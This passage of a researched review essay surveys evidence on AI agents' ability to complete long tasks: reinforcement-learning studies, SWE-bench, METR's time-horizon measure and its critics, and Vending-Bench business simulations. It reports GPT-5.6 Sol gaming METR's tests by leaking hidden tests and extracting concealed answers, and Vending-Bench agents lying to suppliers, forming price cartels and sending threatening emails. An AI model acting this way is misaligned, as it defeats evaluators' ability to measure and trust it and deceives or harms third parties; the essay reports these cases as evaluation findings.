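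In Sokoban, the model's written reasoning also shrank, from an average of 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 rounds. Models trained without any written reasoning did nearly as well there as those trained with it (20.7% against 21.5%) and better on a version with unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). The checker scored only the result, so incoherent reasoning followed by a lucky solution earned the same reward as a sound plan.

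A follow-up found a collapse that the usual warning signs miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, showed that a model's reasoning can stay varied from one attempt to the next and still ignore the task. They split the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts,

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X),

where X is the input, H(Z|X) is the variety among attempts at one input, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it belongs to. Developers usually monitor only H(Z|X). To estimate the other part, the researchers checked whether the model's own probabilities could match a piece of reasoning to the right prompt among the others in a batch. With 64 prompts and reasoning that ignores its input, the match is right 1.56% of the time, which is chance. One such measure of dependence on the input had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of variety had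 slightly negative ones.

The studies disagree on whether to penalize a model for moving far from its starting point during training. Most algorithms include such a penalty, as the InstructGPT method does. *RAGEN* reports better results without it, but Pu and colleagues' model scored 7.0 points lower when they removed it. They think the penalty matters more when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of tasks, as theirs did, than when it has plenty of new ones. Stable training evidently still depended on practitioners' judgment in 2026, so an unimpressive agent may reflect a failed training run more than a limit of the approach.

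### Written reasoning as a separate change

The training that produced reasoning models like o1 also uses reinforcement learning. In the basic form of this training, the model thinks at length and then gives one answer, without acting in an outside environment. It learns to check its work and try another route. These skills should also help an agent, much as reasoning helped models in the adding test by Sinha and colleagues.

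Reasoning alone does not explain the AppWorld results. Before Pu and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-14B could already reason in writing but completed only about a third of the normal tasks. An agent built on an ordinary instruction-tuned model and trained with LOOP beat one based on the much larger o1 by about nine percentage points.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested models on 43 sets of questions, making them answer at once without a written chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes, though the uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The equivalent figure for leading models had doubled about every year since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons of hours for recent models, based on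 agents doing software tasks. The gap suggests that long work depends heavily on writing things down, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of tools and different tasks.

Three minutes is also no longer the latest figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an update from September 2026, puts OpenAI's newer model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 question sets, which left too few hard questions to fit a reliable curve. The real data for short answers gave an estimate of 150 minutes. This fell to about 19 minutes after the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. When a commenter asked what justified this assumption, the researchers replied that Astra still did poorly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, where it scored 31%. The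 estimate therefore depends partly on judgment, but Astra is clearly an improvement. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it got 55% right when answering immediately, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5.

In the update, researchers also added 500 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) to competition mathematics prompts, and Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no reasoning, so part of the benefit of longer reasoning text apparently comes from the extra computation a model does while processing it.

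### SWE-bench from 2% to its ceiling

SWE-bench is the best-known record of the overall change. Each system tries to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and the project's tests then check the result. In the original 2023 study by Jimenez and colleagues, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It received the report with some retrieved files and had to write the whole fix in one reply.

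In 2024 the SWE-agent scaffold, which lets a model search files, edit them and run tests, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench from 1.31% to 12.47% without any change to the model. Later that year OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems screened by human reviewers, and by late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of them. The selection is easier than the full set, so the earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable, but the choice of problems alone cannot explain a rise from 2% to 81%.

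In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit showing that the benchmark had become unreliable, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A system that fixed every bug properly but had no knowledge of the hidden tests might therefore score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

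Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, but other faults raise them. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of reported solutions reflected weak tests or leaked training data. A difference of a few points between two leading models therefore means very little. These problems affect the comparison by Pu and colleagues less, because the team removed every project in SWE-bench Verified from its training tasks, and anything the model remembered from earlier training would have raised its score both before and after training on those tasks.

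### How much belongs to the scaffold

In each row of the table above, the researchers changed the model's training but not its scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain those gains. In results collected by Pu and colleagues, scaffold changes also improved a fixed model, but by less than training did. Doubling the number of turns and nearly doubling the text it could use raised the untrained Qwen3-14B from 22.8% to 32.4% on AppWorld's normal set. The same untrained model reached 42.0% with ReMe, a system that gives it a memory of useful procedures, compared with 83.2% after training.

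Scaffolds had less room to improve the results of stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.9% in a simple loop and 89.3% in ASSAY, a scaffold that supplies written skills and hides those that do not help with a given task. But results can still differ a lot between scaffolds. GPT-4.1 scored 56.5% in one that compresses its record and 73.2% in another that divides the work among several agents. These figures come from research groups that used different test conditions, so they indicate only the rough size of these differences.

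For the models and tasks in these studies, training contributed more than the scaffold. Chen and colleagues, who stress how much a better scaffold can do, are more cautious about long tasks in general and say that measuring how much the model and the scaffold each contribute is still an open problem. The two positions are compatible because an AppWorld run fits in one context window. Once a project outgrows the window, the agent depends on notes, memory files and summaries, and even a well-trained model loses its earlier work without them.

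The division also becomes less clear as developers train models to use their scaffolds. Memory-R1, one of the systems in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model what to store in an external memory and how to use it later. A memory file is part of the scaffold, but its value depends on whether the model writes useful notes. On the challenge set, the extra turns helped Qwen3-14B even more after training than before, raising the trained model's score from 54.6% to 66.1%.

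### What instruction tuning had left out

The claim that instruction tuning alone does not make an agent is well supported when it refers to reliability. Instruction-tuned models completed between a fifth and two fifths of AppWorld tasks, and training on whole attempts roughly doubled or tripled that share in the same loop and on the same tasks. But the claim is wrong if it means that these models can't act over many steps at all, because they would then have failed every attempt and the algorithm would have had no successes to reinforce.

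Much of this training produces specialists. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a test of travel planning with up to 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls, reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct outperformed Google's far stronger Gemini 3 Pro after being trained for such conversations. This doesn't show that it became the better agent for other work. The leading assistants were trained on a much wider range of tasks, but how far their skill extends to tasks whose results can't be checked has to be tested separately.

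The most important point for the argument about risk is that training a chat model on multi-step tasks takes few resources. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that chat models were different in kind from agents and might remain so. Ngo had suggested that agency would need selection during training, and Turner had offered reassurance only about models that had not been trained for autonomy. Five researchers then had an openly available 14-billion-parameter model practise on 90 tasks, which raised its success rate from a third to more than four fifths.

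## How long a task models can complete, by METR's measure

Training on whole attempts raised scores on AppWorld and SWE-bench, but a benchmark percentage doesn't show how long a task a model can complete. METR, which tested GPT-4 agents in 2023 under the name ARC Evals, proposed measuring task length by how long the task takes a human in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). The paper's graph soon became the best-known evidence on the first part of the 2023 claim, that models cannot complete long tasks.

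### From success rates to a length of time

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

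The researchers timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had no such times for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times in a scaffold, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success p from the human time t:

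p = σ( β (log h − log t) ) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where σ is again the logistic function. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/β).

For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve predicts a success rate of 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. With β = 2, the 80% horizon would rise to 30 minutes, but the success rate on four-hour tasks would fall to 6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was close to the first case, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

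All these times are human working time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can run. METR reports that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR also does not count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

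The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release.

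| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
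| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | Very wide; close to the limit of the suite |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its curve fitting by removing a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow, as Alexander Barry explained in a note for METR later that month. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 do not and are probably somewhat too high. The error is small compared with the intervals and even smaller compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

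GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes is consistent with its poor score on GAIA, where the questions took people longer than that. But GPT-4 also failed most WebArena tasks, which took students less than 3.5 minutes, so a horizon measured on programming tasks evidently does not apply to tasks on websites.

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs by a later GPT-4 version and by o1, the reasoning model from late 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only two of its 32, although the tasks it failed were harder. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early, with 16 cases compared with eight for GPT-4. The longer horizon therefore came partly from better recovery after mistakes, which the agents of 2023 had lacked.

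### How fast the horizon has doubled

Estimates of the growth rate differ by a factor of almost three, depending on the tasks and the years included. Besides METR's own suites, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a similar method to a different benchmark and had language models estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

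| Tasks | Models from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite, as first published | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (interval 166 to 240) |
| Original suite with later models added | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Original suite | 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| Expanded suite | 2023 onward | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Original suite | 2024 onward | 109 days |
| Expanded suite | 2024 onward | 89 days |
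| SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023 through 2024 | About 70 days |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to February 2026 | About 5 months |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Progress did speed up, since the doubling time on both of METR's task suites is shorter when earlier years are left out. But part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the expanded one, because the expanded suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure is also based on few models and predates the March correction, which lowered the most recent horizons and should therefore lengthen the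 doubling time somewhat.

The doubling time for SWE-bench Verified is probably too short, because annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs take people who are new to a project. Their underestimates make the weaker models' time horizons too short, which exaggerates the growth from weaker to stronger models.

Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from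 GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell between two and 30 minutes, whereas later gains came where each doubling was harder.

Forecasts are even less certain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the data, and all four fitted equally well. Models reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if it accelerates. Both ranges are 95% intervals that assume the chosen curve is correct, so neither includes the possibility that growth slows down.

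### Testing the half-life model

The horizon at 50% does not determine the horizon at 80% or 99%, which most practical work would require. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that connects them. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

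S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to survive both days.

Setting S(t) to 80% gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. This is the formula p^n from the step-by-step argument, with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole attempt to fail. He also thought the fit suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

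Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted the rule fairly well, with an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. The rule worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder reported a measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, which makes the ratio 0.09.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord withdrew the rule after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which success falls as exp(−(t/λ)^k). The risk of failure is constant if k = 1 and declines as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

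With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, which would have explained the gap. But its estimated k was similar to that of other agents, and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

Some of the gap may come from how METR fits the curve. Barry points out that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the whole curve shallower. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from roughly a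 tenth to more than a fifth without any change in performance on longer tasks. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is weaker evidence against a constant risk of failure than it first appears.

A deeper problem is that the curve compares different tasks, while Ord's explanation concerns what happens during a single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. It looks as if 55% of attempts fail in the first hour and only 21% of the remaining ones fail in the second, although the risk is constant within each task. The apparent risk falls because most attempts at the hard tasks fail in the first hour, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

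In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like those of METR and Hamilton cannot show that the risk of failure declines within a task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the risk declines, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it is shorter.

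In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the matching task was clearly more than twice as long. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the matching task was clearly less than twice as long, which suggests a rising risk. On the expanded suite, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise in risk.

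Even a clear result could mean either that errors accumulate during a run, as they did in the adding test by Sinha and colleagues, or that longer tasks become harder for models faster than they become longer for people. Zhao notes that a model mostly gets the same result each time it tries a task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. So whether a model can do a task at all matters more than bad luck during the run. The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb, but it no longer supports the conclusion that agents fail because they can't repair mistakes.

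### Objections and METR's replies

The sharpest published criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten anyone. His first objection is that the tasks are artificial. A program scores every task, none involves other agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences from real work and scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in their study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

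METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In its view, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real changes to METR's own software, which took outside contractors between five and 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models did as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might therefore take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

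METR's stronger reply is that models improved at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of someone's job, but it does not refute the trend. The reply covers only tasks that a program can score. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and in November 2026 it turned to a new task suite and to judgment tasks.

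Witkin's second objection concerns the people whose times METR measured. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the paper used 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks, about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, but it also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest, compared with $100 for working an hour longer. The bonuses therefore limited the incentive to work slowly, at least for people who had a chance of being fastest.

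The small sample is a more serious problem. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose length METR overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

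Comparisons with people are even more sensitive to assumptions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which a model starts to do worse than METR's human workers. By that standard, Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with them. But if well-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation gives a horizon of 35.9 minutes. Here too the trend is more robust than the level, since that assumption moved the predicted date for reaching human level only from early to late 2026.

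Witkin also suspected that models had seen some solutions in training. About a third of the task families he could check had solutions online. Barry tested the suspicion by dropping the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions he counted as public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by almost five hours (40%), to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other machine learning research tasks, so memorisation looks unlikely.

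The measure's most serious weakness for current models is the shortage of very long tasks. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but people had been timed on only five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kwa himself wrote in a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

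Finally, a 50% success rate would be too low for an employee. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, and says the 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days in the original paper, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon). But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, and these estimates are disputed. Moss concludes that METR overstates them about tenfold because it does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, while Barry's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%. Ord notes that at 99%, the Weibull curve gives a horizon one twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and the data cannot show which is right. METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure that level properly. It is therefore unknown how long a task models can complete with high reliability, even when their 50% horizon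 is well established.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) encountered a different problem with the measure when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer.

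| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that, under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. But each rule for handling cheating distorts the result. Counting every cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may have just found a quicker way to pass. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so there is little evidence of where the curve should fall.

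METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

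The cheating also complicates the link between long tasks and goals. Agents in 2023 usually failed tasks because they got lost or stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed under METR's rules because it reached a passing score, sometimes with considerable skill, by means the task's instructions did not allow.

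## Models left to run shops, games and projects for days or months

METR's tasks end when a program scores the result, but a model running a shop has to keep making money week after week without being told what to do next. These trials are therefore most relevant to the second part of the 2023 claim, that models do not keep pursuing a goal someone gives them. They also require business skill, so a model can do badly even if it keeps pursuing its goal.

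### A vending machine run by email

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, simulates a business in which each task is easy, so that failures would mostly reflect the length of the job. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as moving goods from the storeroom to the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

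GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about their products. A formula calculates each product's daily sales from its base sales, reference price and price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. If a drink has base sales of ten and an elasticity of −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales to about eight. The simulation then adjusts that number for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. The agent doesn't see the formula, so it has to learn from its sales.

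Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours, but the model could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record. It had a scratchpad and two databases for anything older. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, which counted its cash, including any still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each of nine models had five runs. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the same job for five hours through a chat interface. The table shows the results for the person and five of the models.

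| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini both beat the person on average, but their results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst, while o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five. But o3-mini earned about $4.70 for each day on which it was still selling, less than the person's daily average of about $5.10. The person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the job, but a single human run cannot confirm that.

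### How the businesses collapsed

Most breakdowns started with a delivery. The supplier's email gave an arrival date, and on that morning the agent told its helper to restock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. The models treated the error as a crisis, although checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without a sale meant the business had failed, and announced that it was closing it. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It replied to the scaffold's prompt to continue its mission by saying that "the business is dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, just before a delivery, and accused the supplier of keeping the money. Its emails grew more threatening until it gave the supplier one second to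 pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it would advance to the next day but did not issue the command to do so, and it achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one case. It wrote that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and stories about itself. It then used the date on an old email to infer that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

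Sonnet's refusal to continue began with a factual mistake, as many of the failed runs of 2023 did. It looks like the loss of a goal, but the model would have had no reason to give up the goal if it had corrected the mistake. Some other runs do suggest that the model's persistence itself was weak. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because it tended to let the days pass without trying to sell anything.

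The timing of the models' breakdowns suggests that full context windows didn't cause them. Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, and its sales stopped after 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, long before its window would have filled at 111. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with smaller ones.

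This is good evidence that a growing input was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because most models stopped selling after the context window had filled and old messages had begun to drop out. The scaffold provided memory tools to counter forgetting, but the models used them poorly. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day on its scratchpad and never reread any of them.

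### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run and the instructions clearer. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late, send something other than what they promised, or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. A run covers a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions say that only the final bank balance counts, and the scaffold has better notes and a reminder system. Andon Labs has published scores for new models as they appeared, including a batch in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The most recent scores, from November, come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

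| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

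These amounts are not comparable with those from the first version, which had shorter runs and a different score, so the pattern of activity is more informative. In early 2025, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days, and in a typical run each model's sales eventually stopped. According to Andon Labs, the best current models use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year. This is a clear improvement in persistence, though the better notes, the reminders and the more explicit goal must have contributed to it.

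Business judgment has improved less. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best model earned about a quarter of that. Because the estimate is a calculation, it shows how much better models could do in the simulation, but not what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. Price is also a poor predictor of performance. A simulated year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

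Agents in the second version also misbehaved in ways that the confused agents of early 2025 hardly could. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a variant in which several agents run competing machines at one location. Claude Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers.

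In September 2026 Andon Labs reported that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

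All of this served the assigned goal. The models were told that the bank balance was the only measure of success, and they pursued it by means that an employer would probably forbid. Conduct has not consistently improved or worsened across models. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. High scores do not require dishonesty, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than the three models that did.

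### Games and shared projects

The scaffold's contribution is easier to see in games. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three gym badges in the video game Pokémon Red. The model received the screen as input, kept simple notes and used commands to press buttons. An older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

Three months later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, with much more help. Joel Z, an independent engineer, had built a scaffold that turned the game's internal data into text, kept a map of explored areas and provided helper agents for finding routes and solving puzzles. Google reported that the first complete run took 813 hours and a second one, after changes to the scaffold, took about 406. Joel Z warned against using the run to compare models.

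Gemini's run also shows that persistence can do harm. The model concluded that it needed tea, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game, and spent many hours looking for it.

*TALES* (2025), a suite of text-adventure games, allows a more controlled comparison because every model plays in the same simple loop, without aids built for a particular game. The leading models of early 2025 did well on games researchers generated for testing, but even the best scored below 15% on games people wrote for entertainment, which are longer and less predictable. Part of the success in Pokémon therefore probably came from help that models would not have in a new game.

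The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage opened to the public in April 2025, gave four models a computer each, a shared chat and the common goal of raising money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in the first month. Viewers could write to the agents, and some helped while others distracted them, so the total is weak evidence of what the models could do alone. But the agents had to deal with real people, which was also the main difficulty in Anthropic's shop.

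### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked it and secretly acted as the wholesaler. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the agent's instructions to generate profits and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

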